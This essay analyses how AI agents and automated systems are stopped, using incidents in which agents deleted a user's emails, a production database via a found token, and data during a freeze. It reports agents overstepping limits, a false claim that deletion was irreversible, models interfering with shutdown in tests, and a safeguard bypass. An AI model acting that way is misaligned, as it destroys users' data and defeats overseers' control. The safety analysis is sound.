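Knight's staff could have disconnected the router but were slow to do it. In February 2026, Summer Yue, whom Tom's Hardware identifies as director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, tried to stop an AI agent almost immediately, but her stop command had no effect. She was using OpenClaw, a program that takes instructions through a messaging app and lets an AI model run commands on the user's computer. She had asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to.

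According to Yue's posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces, this arrangement had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier part of a conversation so that the rest fits into the model's limited working memory. Compaction removed her instruction to wait, and the agent started deleting emails.

Yue's screenshot shows that at 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept issuing commands to clear out old mail. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and killed the processes there. Detection and diagnosis had taken about a minute. The delay came from the third part of the sum, because the controls on her phone did not work and she had to get to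 the computer.

OpenClaw's developers had already provided a way to stop it by message. The software around the model recognises certain phrases as orders to abort. In a test version dated 24 February, OpenClaw (2026) added phrases including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", and allowed exclamation marks. The release notes don't mention Yue, but the new phrases match her messages of 6:01 and 6:03, so the change was probably a response to them. If so, she had a working stop command but didn't guess its wording. The program still requires the phrase to be the whole message, so her message of 6:02 might fail even now.

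An ordinary message is a weaker control than most users would assume. According to OpenClaw's documentation from May 2026, a new message does not, by default, abort a tool that is already running. Users who want their latest message to abort the current run have to change a setting. A longer list of stop phrases is an improvement, but a frightened person should not have to find the right words, just as a factory worker should not have to work out how to press an emergency stop.

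Yue did not say in her posts whether she got the emails back. She may well have, because the agent's commands referred to putting them in the trash, and email services usually keep deleted messages for some time.

### Deletions too fast to interrupt

Yue had several minutes in which a better control could have saved part of her inbox, whereas Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, had nine seconds. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and vehicles. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database on Friday 24 April 2026.

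The agent was doing routine work in a staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when it found a credential that did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It found in an unrelated file an access token, a digital key that Crane had created for managing web addresses, and used it to send a single delete command to Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. The token had authority over the whole account. Railway's system deleted the volume without requiring confirmation, along with the backups stored on it.

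Crane's only safeguards against the agent itself were written instructions, including a rule against destructive commands that the user had not requested. He was in touch with Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but even a response sixty times faster would have been too late.

Recovery took far longer than the deletion. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could retrieve the data. He restored a three-month-old backup and spent the Saturday helping rental firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails as their customers arrived to collect cars. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Railway eventually restored everything, and that both chief executives said this took 30 minutes from when they connected.

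Railway had kept separate backups off-site. In the company's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the deletion made the customer's backups look unavailable. Most of the 30 hours therefore went on reaching someone who could find out what still existed and restore it. A faster answer from Railway would have helped a customer standing at a rental counter on Saturday morning.

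The outcome of the Replit case of July 2025 also depended on recovery. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out an AI agent from the coding company Replit. He had declared a freeze on all changes and, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), had told the agent not to change code without permission. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent nevertheless deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

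Lemkin's controls were all instructions to the agent, and none removed its access to the live data. According to SFist (2025), the fixes Masad announced included separating development databases from live ones. That separation does not depend on the agent following instructions.

Afterwards the agent wrongly told Lemkin that he could not undo the deletion. The Stack points out that Lemkin seemed to believe this, although Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that covered database changes. According to Vanlightly, he tried the rollback anyway and got his data back. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page also says the false claim delayed recovery, but it mentions "significant data loss", which may refer to the deletion itself. Vanlightly's account is more specific and fits the documentation, so Lemkin probably recovered most or all of the data.

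Asking the agent what happened is a natural but poor way to start a diagnosis. Crane also did this, and published the reply as a confession. A model can write a convincing explanation of what it did, or of what is now impossible, without checking either. Reading the logs and the hosting company's documentation takes longer, but in Lemkin's case the documentation was right.

### The argument for taking people out of the sequence

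These cases suggest that a human stop cannot be the main protection against fast damage. A person needs at least a few seconds to notice a fault and usually minutes to understand it, and software can do all its damage in less time than that. The main protection therefore has to work without waiting for a person.

Several mechanisms could do this, and they affect different parts of the calculation.

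- A preset limit reduces the rate of damage or its ceiling. A token that could manage web addresses and nothing else would have set the ceiling at PocketOS close to zero.
- An approval step holds the rate at zero while a person thinks, because the action does not begin until someone agrees to it.
- An automatic cut-off removes diagnosis from T and makes the action almost immediate. OpenAI's planned termination of evaluations when nobody answers a page belongs here.
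- A delay before an action becomes final leaves T as it was, but moves the point at which the damage is permanent.

Crane's demands after the deletion combine several of these measures. He wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as typing the volume's name or approving the request by text message. He also wants tokens restricted by operation and environment, and backups stored away from the data they protect. More generally, he argues that instructions to a model are advice, so the surrounding systems have to enforce the limits, and the experiences of Yue and Lemkin support this.

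Crane writes that every Railway token had complete authority. Abdelwahab replies for Railway that the company did offer narrower tokens, down to a single project, but concedes that the creation process did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required. The difference is small for someone in Crane's position, because users who have to discover a limit for themselves will often not have it in place when they need it.

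A limit also has to be on the route the system actually takes. Railway's website already gave users 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but the older programming interface that the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Knight had the same weakness. Several of its systems checked orders before they reached the router, but there was no adequate check on the orders the router sent out. An agent can also get around a limit on its tools. As far as Crane knew, the agent at PocketOS had been given no tool for deleting volumes, but it deleted one with a key that someone had left in a file. So Abdelwahab is too optimistic in claiming that agents cannot go rogue if they connect through Railway's newer server for AI tools, which offers only a predefined set.

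Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through its programming interface. This seems to be the best of the remedies for deleted data, and it keeps people in the sequence. Crane noticed the deletion within ten minutes, which was too late to stop it after a delay of nine seconds. A 48-hour delay would have left him almost two days to spare. The argument is right about human speed, but it doesn't follow that machines must make the decision, because sometimes delaying the machine's action gives people enough time to intervene.

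### Cut-offs that misfire

An automatic cut-off can itself malfunction, as Railway found less than four weeks after the PocketOS deletion. On 19 May 2026 an automated process at Google Cloud, which hosted some of Railway's most important systems, suspended Railway's account by mistake. The process affected many accounts, and nobody warned the customers first, according to *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026), which gives Railway's side. InfoQ (2026) reported that Google had issued no public statement explaining the suspension.

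People corrected the mistake quickly. Railway's monitoring raised the alarm at 22:10 UTC, staff found the cause nine minutes later, and Google restored access to the account at 22:29. But the outage lasted about eight hours, because restoring the account did not restore the disks, computers and network connections, and each had to be recovered separately. Services that Railway ran on its own or other companies' machines also became unreachable once its stored routing information expired. A second automatic protection then blocked some logins and new builds, when GitHub, which many developers use to store code, began limiting the flood of repeated requests from Railway's recovering systems.

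Railway had caused a smaller incident of the same kind in February, when a change to its abuse-detection system made it shut down legitimate services. One of these was Atuin, a tool for synchronising developers' command histories, which was offline for about two hours, its longest outage in around five years (Atuin, 2026).

Both cut-offs are precedents from ordinary automation, since neither was aimed at a malfunctioning AI agent. They show that a false stop can cost far more than the time needed to reverse it would suggest. In the previous section's calculation, basing C on the 19 minutes between the alarm and the restored account would have given a figure wrong by a factor of about 25.

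The objection is strongest against cut-offs that stop everything on suspicion, as when Google's process closed a whole account. A position limit at Knight would have blocked only further orders from one router, and a delayed deletion blocks nothing. These narrower measures will misfire too, but a misfire holds up only one operation, which a person can review while everything else continues. Weak evidence is therefore enough to justify them, as it is for a pause that does little harm, but not to justify shutting down an entire business.

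Limits also work only against faults that somebody has imagined, at least in outline. Knight had a control that rejected orders priced more than 9.5 per cent away from the market. It did not help because the problem on 1 August was the number of orders, and it did not apply to the 212 original orders anyway. A total limit on money, records or messages would not stop an agent from sending one disastrous email, but it catches more than a rule about one kind of mistake, since the designer needs to know only how much activity is too much.

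### Approvals that nobody reads

An approval step can prevent a single disastrous action only if someone reads the request, and people often approve things without reading them. Knight is an example, though the case involved a document rather than an agent. In March 2012 its chief executive signed the annual certification required by the market access rule. He did not notice that the text certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. Eight senior employees had signed supporting certifications with a similar error, and all of them believed the firm was in compliance. If nine executives can miss such an error in a legal document they are signing, a developer who has already approved dozens of permission requests in an afternoon is unlikely to scrutinise the next one.

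How carefully a person reads approval requests depends heavily on how many there are. An agent might ask for approval 300 times a day, with two of the requests dangerous. At 20 seconds each, reading them properly takes 100 minutes, which may be more time than the agent saves. Someone who clicks "yes" every time will be right 298 times, so the habit forms as easily as the habit of ignoring alarms that are usually false. If the agent needed approval only for irreversible actions, there might be five requests a day, and the same person would have time to read them.

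The request must also state the fact that matters to the decision. At PocketOS, the agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. That explanation may not be accurate, but a human could easily have made the same guess. A prompt that identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits would not have corrected it. Crane's proposed wording, which states that the volume contains production data, would have had a good chance of doing so. Having to type the volume's name helps for the same reason, and it is hard to do absent-mindedly.

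The approval step also has to be outside the agent's control. Yue had told the agent to wait for her approval, but that instruction existed only as a sentence in the model's working memory, and it disappeared when the memory was full. Built-in modes can fail too. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which Cursor's agent ran commands after the user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in the mode that was supposed to restrict it.

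Delaying an action, where possible, is usually better than requiring approval for it, because a person who agreed without reading can still change their mind the next day. Deletions can be delayed, but stock orders have to go out at once, so they need a limit instead. Approvals are best kept for the rarer actions that are both irreversible and too important to leave to a limit, such as a large payment to a new recipient. Approval requests should be few enough that the person being asked still finds them unusual.

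## Stopping the whole system without causing new harm

Killing the processes on Summer Yue's Mac mini ended the deletions because everything her agent was doing depended on that machine. A company's agents seldom depend on a single machine. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that powerful AI systems run across several computers, so a company can turn off individual servers without stopping the system.

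### What can outlast a stopped process

The reach of a stop is how much of a system's activity it ends. Killing a single process may leave all of these untouched:

- other running instances of the agent, including any helpers that it started itself
- credentials it obtained, and the sessions it opened with them
- instructions it has already sent to systems that will carry them out without it
- copies of the model's weights on other machines
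- models whose weights the developer has published, which anyone may be running

Other instances are fairly easy to stop if someone has kept a list of them. In IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert advises firms to list their agents, divide them into small groups and give each workload its own identity, which the cloud platform can cut off.

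Without an inventory, even careful staff will probably miss something. Suppose an agent's work is spread over 20 processes, accounts and scheduled jobs, and staff have a 95 per cent chance of finding each one. If the chances are independent, the probability of finding all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent. With a 99 per cent chance of finding each one, it rises to about 82 per cent.

Credentials are harder because revoking one does not always end the access it gave. A website may keep an agent logged in after someone changes the password. Some services issue signed tokens that other systems accept without checking with the issuer, so these can keep working until they expire. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends credentials with a time limit. If a credential lasts an hour, a forgotten instance loses its access within the hour, provided it cannot renew the credential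 itself.

A stored copy of the weights does nothing, but a scheduled job or an unsuspecting colleague may load it. The developer therefore has to find every copy it controls. OpenAI was still restricting a little-used checkpoint ten days after it began containment in July. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot stop the copies that others run. Gulf News argues in an opinion piece that any promise of a shutdown should therefore explain its limits.

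Jason Rebholz, who runs the agent-monitoring company Evoke Security, told IT Brew that a universal off switch for AI is about as feasible as shutting down the internet globally. He recommends that firms control their own agents and defend themselves against everyone else's. His comparison is probably right for models whose weights are public, but it goes too far for a model that runs only on its developer's servers. The developer can withdraw such a model from everyone, as Anthropic did in June 2026.

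### A payment agent after the stop

Gulf News uses a hypothetical payment agent to show why stopping an agent may not stop what it has begun. To add illustrative numbers, suppose a company lets an agent pay its suppliers' invoices, and one morning a forged email persuades it to replace a large supplier's bank details. An accountant notices at 2 p.m. and shuts the agent down, but by then it has handled 40 invoices from that supplier, each for £2,000.

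| Payment at 2 p.m. | Number | Does killing the agent prevent it? | What staff must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared but not sent to the bank | 5 | Yes | Correct the details before anyone sends it |
| Sent and pending at the bank | 9 | No | Ask the bank to cancel it |
| Scheduled at the bank for that evening | 14 | No | Remove it from the bank's schedule |
| Completed | 12 | No | Ask the bank to try to recover the money |

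Shutting down the agent saves £10,000 of the £80,000. Calling the bank quickly might save another £46,000, and the bank may or may not be able to recover the remaining £24,000. Calling the bank is therefore the accountant's quickest way to protect the money, because most of the payments are now there. Freezing the company's account would also stop payments nobody has found yet, but it might delay wages.

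The false bank details are still in the supplier's record. If nobody corrects them, a clerk may pay the next invoice by hand a week later and send the money to the same fraudster, even though the agent is switched off. Staff also need to check whether the agent changed other suppliers' details, and whether another instance, perhaps at a subsidiary, received the same email. The agent may have told the real supplier that its invoices were paid, in which case the supplier could be shipping goods because it expects a payment that will never arrive.

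Stopping the agent can cause a new error. If staff kill it after the bank has accepted a payment but before the agent has recorded it, the company's books will show the invoice as unpaid, and the agent may pay it again after restarting. The standard remedy in software engineering is to give each payment a unique reference and have the receiving system reject any reference it has already received. Without this protection, someone has to compare the books with the bank's records before restarting the agent.

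Gulf News warns that staff could see a quiet dashboard and think the problem is over while connected services are still processing earlier instructions. It recommends that staff check unfinished transactions, correct the records and find out whether scheduled work is still active before they restart anything. In the example, these checks could easily take the rest of the day, although stopping the agent took seconds.

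### Cutting an agent off from its model

On 20 August 2026, the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Managing the cyber risk of agentic AI*. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* describes it as interim advice that formal guidance will eventually replace. The NCSC wrote it after several incidents in which AI systems did things nobody had approved.

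The NCSC advises organisations that they should always be able to "pull the plug" on autonomous agents immediately. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, it warns that stopping the agent's own process may not be enough. Organisations may also need controls that quickly restrict network access and interrupt communication between agents and the infrastructure that runs their models.

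If operators block the exchange between an agent's software and its model, the software soon runs out of actions to carry out. If many agents use the same model service, one block can halt them all, including instances missing from the inventory. Restricting network access prevents the software from reaching the bank or the customer database, even if it still has actions waiting. Neither measure would cancel the 14 payments scheduled for the evening, because the bank can make them without anything more from the agent.

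How much disconnecting an agent achieves depends on what it could already reach. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) describes the NCSC's four levels of network access. At level 1, the agent can reach the whole internet. Level 2 limits it to an approved list of destinations, and level 3 to the service that runs its model. At level 4, it has no outside connection, and the model runs inside the sandbox with it.

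An agent at level 1 may have started work in places its operators do not know about, so they may know little about what is still running after they cut the connection. At level 3 there is only one connection, and cutting it both isolates the agent and removes its access to its model. An agent at level 4 does not use the network, so it can keep computing after someone unplugs the network cable. Its operators have to stop the machine itself, but they can take a little longer because the agent cannot harm anyone outside.

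The NCSC also recommends giving each agent its own identity, so that staff can suspend the agent at fault without locking out a person or program that would otherwise share its account. Another suggestion is to keep credentials in a proxy, an intermediate program that adds them to the agent's requests without showing them to the agent. Shutting down the proxy then removes the agent's access even if nobody can find the agent. A proxy would have helped PocketOS by keeping the key out of the files where its agent found it.

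Turner reports that the NCSC wants organisations to make it easy for outsiders to trace an agent's activity back to them, for example by using internet addresses that other people can look up. Hugging Face had to defend itself in July without knowing whose agents had broken in. If the attack had come from an address clearly registered to OpenAI, Hugging Face could have telephoned OpenAI, the one company able to stop the agents at their source. This would help only in some cases, because an escaped agent may operate through someone else's machine.

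In tests, some models have interfered with their own shutdown. The NCSC warns that agents may find weaknesses in the technical controls around them, and recommends several layers of isolation so that one flaw does not let an agent escape.

Turner notes that the agency expects effective practice to change as the evidence develops. Its advice on halting follows from how agents work, and the July incident supports it, but none of the accounts of the guidance describes a trial showing how quickly an organisation can make these cuts. Even an organisation that can stop an agent immediately must still decide whether doing so is wise, and what the system should do just afterwards.

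### The Cruise accident

A robotaxi accident in San Francisco shows that the moments after a stop can be more dangerous than the fault that caused it. At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman who was crossing Market Street at Fifth Street against the signal. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked hard but hit her, ran over her and stopped.

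The car then started moving again to pull over, because its software had registered a collision. The woman was still underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at around 7 miles an hour before stopping again. She survived with severe injuries.

Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the software had misclassified the accident as a collision with the side of the car. The software therefore directed the car to pull over to reach a "minimal risk condition", the term self-driving engineers use for a safe state. The side of the road is usually a good place for a damaged car, since a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause another crash. Exponent also concluded that an alert human driver would have known something had happened and would not have driven on without checking.

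The pull-over manoeuvre made sense after a minor collision because it cleared the lane. In August 2023 about ten Cruise cars had stalled in San Francisco's North Beach district and blocked the street, and the city's fire department had repeatedly complained about robotaxis obstructing its crews. But the manoeuvre was safe only if nobody was under or beside the car. When the car first stopped, it was in a safe state, or the closest one available, and the software then moved it without establishing that nobody was there.

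When Cruise met officials in the following days, it did not point out that the car had dragged the woman, although it maintained that it had played them the full video. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had at first seen only footage ending with the initial stop. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information.

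| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for carrying passengers |
| 26 October 2023 | Cruise halted its driverless cars throughout the United States |
| November 2023 | Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their behaviour after a collision; its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned |
| December 2023 | Cruise dismissed nine executives and cut about 900 jobs, 24 per cent of its staff |
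| June 2024 | California's utilities commission imposed a penalty of $112,500 |
| September 2024 | The federal road safety regulator imposed a penalty of $1.5 million |
| November 2024 | Cruise agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000 |
| December 2024 | General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business |

The three penalties total just over $2.1 million, and all concerned what Cruise had told or failed to tell the authorities. In the criminal case, the company admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. The press reported that it settled with the injured woman for between $8 million and $12 million.

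These sums are small beside the loss of the business. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise since buying it in 2016, and expected the withdrawal to save over $1 billion a year. One manoeuvre did not cause all of that loss. Cruise had been losing money heavily before the accident, and General Motors said it was withdrawing because of the time and money needed to expand the service and the growing competition. But the halt kept Cruise's driverless cars off the road while its rivals carried on, so the accident and its handling very likely hastened the withdrawal.

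In its recall, Cruise told the regulator that its cars might pull out of traffic after a crash when they should stay put, and it changed the software to keep them stationary in more cases. The original design had mistakenly treated stopping and clearing the road as one procedure. They need separate decisions, because a car can stop without identifying what it has hit but must identify it before moving out of traffic.

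### Robotaxis that stop in traffic

A robotaxi that stays still whenever it is unsure avoids Cruise's mistake, but a fleet of them can block a city's streets. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire in San Francisco cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes. The company suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

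Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. It said that they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday. Sometimes a car sent a remote employee a request to confirm that it was safe to proceed. With so many lights out at once, the requests came faster than staff could answer them, and the cars waited. Waymo said that it had introduced the confirmations out of caution when it had fewer cars, and that it would adapt them to the larger fleet.

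In a hypothetical case, 20 employees who each need 30 seconds to handle a car's request can answer 40 requests a minute. If 60 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 20 a minute and reaches 300 cars after a quarter of an hour. The next car to join the queue will wait seven and a half minutes, probably blocking someone's way. On a normal day, with ten requests a minute, the same staff could easily keep up, and nobody would notice the weakness.

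Each car's decision to wait was defensible, but many cars made the same decision in the same few hours, and this caused harm because fire engines and ambulances needed the streets during an emergency. Perez calls this kind of problem a networked stop. His main example is the railway, where halting one train affects the trains behind it, so the people who stop it have to coordinate with the rest of the line. A robotaxi company that only tests how one car stops at a time will not discover what the whole fleet does in a power cut.

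Waymo could reduce the number of requests its cars send to remote staff, as it said it would, or keep more staff available than a normal day requires. It could also stop sending cars into an affected area while those already there finish their trips. This would bring the fleet to an orderly stop, and it works best early, before the streets are full. Simply letting cars proceed whenever remote staff are busy would be unsafe, because some of the requests will concern real dangers.

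### What a sudden disconnection does to a power grid

Disconnecting many data centres at once causes a problem for the grid that supplies them. This is a risk of cutting the electricity to stop an AI system, even though that may look like the most certain method. There is good evidence of the problem from Virginia, where data centres are unusually concentrated, although no one there was trying to stop an AI system.

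On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, which protects equipment from voltage surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt transmission line. According to Power Magazine, this caused a permanent fault that eventually put the line out of service. The disturbance made the voltage dip, and protective systems at about 60 data centres switched them to backup power, removing roughly 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids, investigated. Its *Incident Review* warns grid operators that large voltage-sensitive customers may disconnect in this way even when the grid's protection clears a fault normally.

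A grid has to match generation to demand from moment to moment. When a large load disappears, generators briefly produce more power than is being used, so they speed up and the frequency rises. Voltage also rises because less power is flowing through the lines. The operators had not anticipated a simultaneous loss of demand on this scale. NS Energy's *NERC on data centres and grid voltage disturbances* reports that, according to NERC, planners have traditionally prepared for the sudden loss of large power stations instead.

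Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts when 60 data centers dropped off the grid at once* quotes NERC's finding that the voltage did not reach a level that threatened reliability, though grid operators had to act to bring it down. That is less dramatic than the headline suggests. Reconnection took hours, and staff at many of the data centres had to switch the backup systems back to the grid by hand because they did not return automatically after several faults in quick succession.

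Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, a presentation for the regional grid operator PJM, reports that about 3,800 megawatts of demand disconnected from the grid and moved to backup power at 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, after another fault on a 230-kilovolt line. The disconnection was two and a half times the size of the 2024 event and the largest that PJM had experienced. The American Public Power Association reports that the control centre quickly reduced generation to restore the frequency. Supply and demand were back within PJM's balancing limits in nine minutes, compared with the 30 that the standards allow.

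PJM had also recorded an event of about 1,500 megawatts in February 2025, so the grid has absorbed three sudden losses of this kind. The latest recovery was quick, but the trend is a concern. The chair of PJM's operating committee, Emanuel Bernabeu, complained that the data centres are too sensitive and disconnect too early. A successful response to a loss of 3,800 megawatts does not show that operators could manage several times as much, particularly when many power stations are already running as low as they can.

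In these events the computers kept running because backup systems took over the load. Disconnecting a building from the grid to stop a rogue AI system would therefore disturb the electricity supply without stopping the system, at least until the backup fuel ran out. Stopping the system also requires cutting the backup supply. Even pausing the software can reduce demand abruptly if it idles many chips at once, because an idle chip draws much less power.

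For the grid, an orderly shutdown would mean warning the operator and reducing the load in steps. At 200 megawatts a minute, for instance, removing 3,800 megawatts would take 19 minutes. Power stations can follow a gradual decline far more easily than a sudden drop, but 19 minutes is a long time to leave a dangerous AI system running.

### Choosing between an immediate and an ordered stop

An immediate stop, like a category 0 stop for machines, means dealing with the consequences afterward. An ordered stop, like category 1, closes unfinished work before the system shuts down. Perez uses the chemical plant as the model case for an ordered stop.

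The earlier calculation of damage over time can express the choice. Let r again be the rate at which the malfunction does damage, w the time an ordered stop takes, and A the extra harm that an abrupt halt would cause. If the orderly procedure works, it is the better choice when

r × w < A

Suppose the payment agent is sending £10,000 a minute to the wrong account, an orderly stop takes three minutes, and sorting out the books after an abrupt halt would cost £5,000. Waiting for the orderly stop would lose £30,000, so the accountant should kill the agent at once. If the agent is instead filing invoices under the wrong heading, at a cost of £50 a minute, waiting would cost only £150, so it makes sense to let the current payment finish.

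At Cruise, w was a matter of seconds and A was the inconvenience and risk of a car standing in a traffic lane. With a person beneath the car, r was so high that nothing could justify further movement. The software ran the orderly procedure because it was, in effect, using a value of r close to zero. Anyone who orders a gradual stop relies on an estimate of how much harm the system is doing in the meantime, and that estimate is likely to be poor right after an unexplained fault.

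This favours an immediate stop when nobody understands the fault, but only for systems that are safe at rest. A person who doesn't know why a chemical plant is malfunctioning shouldn't cut its power. Engineers have to write the plant's shutdown sequence in advance, as with an agent's wind-down procedure. Perez cites a proposal by Benavoli and colleagues to make an AI agent rank a shutdown command above all its other objectives. They say even this would work only if the surrounding infrastructure "can handle the resulting transition to a safe state".

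Operators can often avoid the choice by immediately stopping the part of the system that does the damage and winding down the rest in an orderly way. For an AI system in a data centre, they can cut its network connections and its access to the model within seconds, leave the electricity on, and reduce the load gradually, if at all. The 19 minutes then matter far less, because the system can no longer reach anyone. A company with a faulty payment agent can ask its bank to hold all payments to suppliers while wages go out as usual, and compare the records afterwards. After a collision, a robotaxi can stand still until a person has looked through its cameras and confirmed that it is safe to move.

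Dividing the system is harder when the harmful output and the useful output are the same. If an AI system controls a plant's valves and begins to set them wrongly, cutting it off leaves the valves with no control. Before disconnecting the AI, the operators need a replacement ready, such as a simple conventional controller or a trained crew. IT Brew raises a similar worry about critical services that come to rely on a model. An immediate stop is acceptable for such services only while a substitute exists.

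Designers can also make the ordered stop shorter. Perez observes that no regulation can reduce the distance a train needs to brake at a given speed, but a speed limit can keep that distance short enough for the hazard. The equivalent for an agent is a limit on unfinished work. An agent allowed only three outstanding payments at a time can wind down in moments, whereas one with hundreds may take all afternoon. Such a limit slows the agent somewhat every day but helps only on the rare day when something goes wrong, so a business will be tempted to relax it.

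Someone also has to decide which kind of stop to use, and few people are well placed to judge both how to stop a system and what stopping it would disrupt. Gulf News notes that technical teams know how to disconnect a system, while business and risk teams know what the interruption would affect. It recommends that they agree before an incident on who can stop the activity and who can approve a restart. The agreement should also cover how to stop it, since r and A are much easier to discuss before an incident than during one.

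Automation makes this preparation more urgent. According to Axios, OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". An abrupt halt works for its internal evaluations, but abruptly stopping a model that helps run a hospital's records or a city's taxis could do more harm than the fault. Cruise's pull-over was also autonomous, and it went wrong within seconds, before anyone could have intervened.

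## What a shutdown costs the organisation

The rule for deciding when to stop used a single number, C, for the cost of stopping. For a company that runs an AI system, C has several parts. Some never appear in the company's accounts, and others may turn out to be smaller than they seemed at the time of the shutdown.

| Cost | A simple way to estimate it | Why the estimate may mislead |
|---|---|---|
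| Lost revenue | Normal daily sales × days out of service | Customers may switch to another of the company's own products |
| Idle computing | Chips × hourly price × hours | The chips may do other work in the meantime |
| Delayed release | Expected daily income × days of delay | The income may arrive later and not be lost |
| Staff moved from other work | Their pay × time away | It leaves out the value of the work they dropped |
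| Harm to customers | Their lost working time | Most of it falls on the customers, apart from any refunds |
| Ground lost to competitors | Customers who leave × what each would have spent | They may have left anyway |

The rows overlap, so adding them up counts some losses twice. A customer who moves to a rival during an outage counts as both lost revenue and lost ground to competitors. The losses also depend on what the company stops. Withdrawing a model from sale affects revenue the same day, while pausing the training of a future model delays the next release but does not affect current sales.

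### An example of idle computing

Imagine that a company pauses a training run on 100,000 accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models, while its engineers investigate a fault for 72 hours. At a price of $2 per chip per hour, the idle computing costs

100,000 × $2 × 72 = $14.4 million

The $14.4 million is the value of computing that the company paid for and did not use. It isn't extra spending, because a company that rents its chips pays for them whether or not it uses them, and one that owns them has already bought them and saves a little electricity while they are idle. If the company can move half the chips to other work, the loss falls to $7.2 million.

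The sum also excludes costs such as repeating lost work and paying the people who investigate and restart the run. If engineers last saved a checkpoint six hours before an abrupt stop, repeating those six hours adds $1.2 million.

The delay to the finished model may cost more than the computing. If the company expects the model to earn $10 million a day and its successor still launches on the original date, a three-day delay costs $30 million because the model is on sale for three fewer days. If the successor is also delayed by three days, the company sells each model for as long as it planned, only later, and loses much less.

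Safeguards added during a pause keep costing money after it ends, so a company that budgets only for the pause will underestimate the cost of restarting safely. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring uses computing equal to roughly 20 per cent of the inference (running a model, as opposed to training it) that it monitors. The share varies a lot between workloads. At 20 per cent across the whole invented cluster, monitoring would cost $960,000 a day, and its total cost would exceed that of the 72-hour pause after 15 days.

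### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, Anthropic had to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from its customers within hours. Neither model had malfunctioned. The US government ordered the restriction because researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The case therefore shows what a sudden withdrawal costs, but it isn't evidence about any other part of stopping a faulty system.

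Anthropic had released both on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, took its findings to officials on the Thursday night, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An official said the administration tried for hours early on Friday to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, without success. A source at the company said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat that it did not explain.

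Anthropic received the written order at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Axios reports that users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. Anthropic therefore had less than five hours' notice, and its customers had less notice than Anthropic did.

The order barred only foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It could comply only by suspending both models for all users.

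The stop was much broader than the order because nobody had built a way to make it narrower. *Total Recall*, by the research firm Forrester, makes this point but adds that a nationality check would be hard to carry out, since customers and the cloud companies that resell the model would have to apply it too. It would also mean collecting people's citizenship details every day for an order that might never come.

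Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic made that model available worldwide the next day, after about 18 days offline.

Customers got Fable 5 back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic, which trained the classifier, says it blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8, instead of Fable 5.

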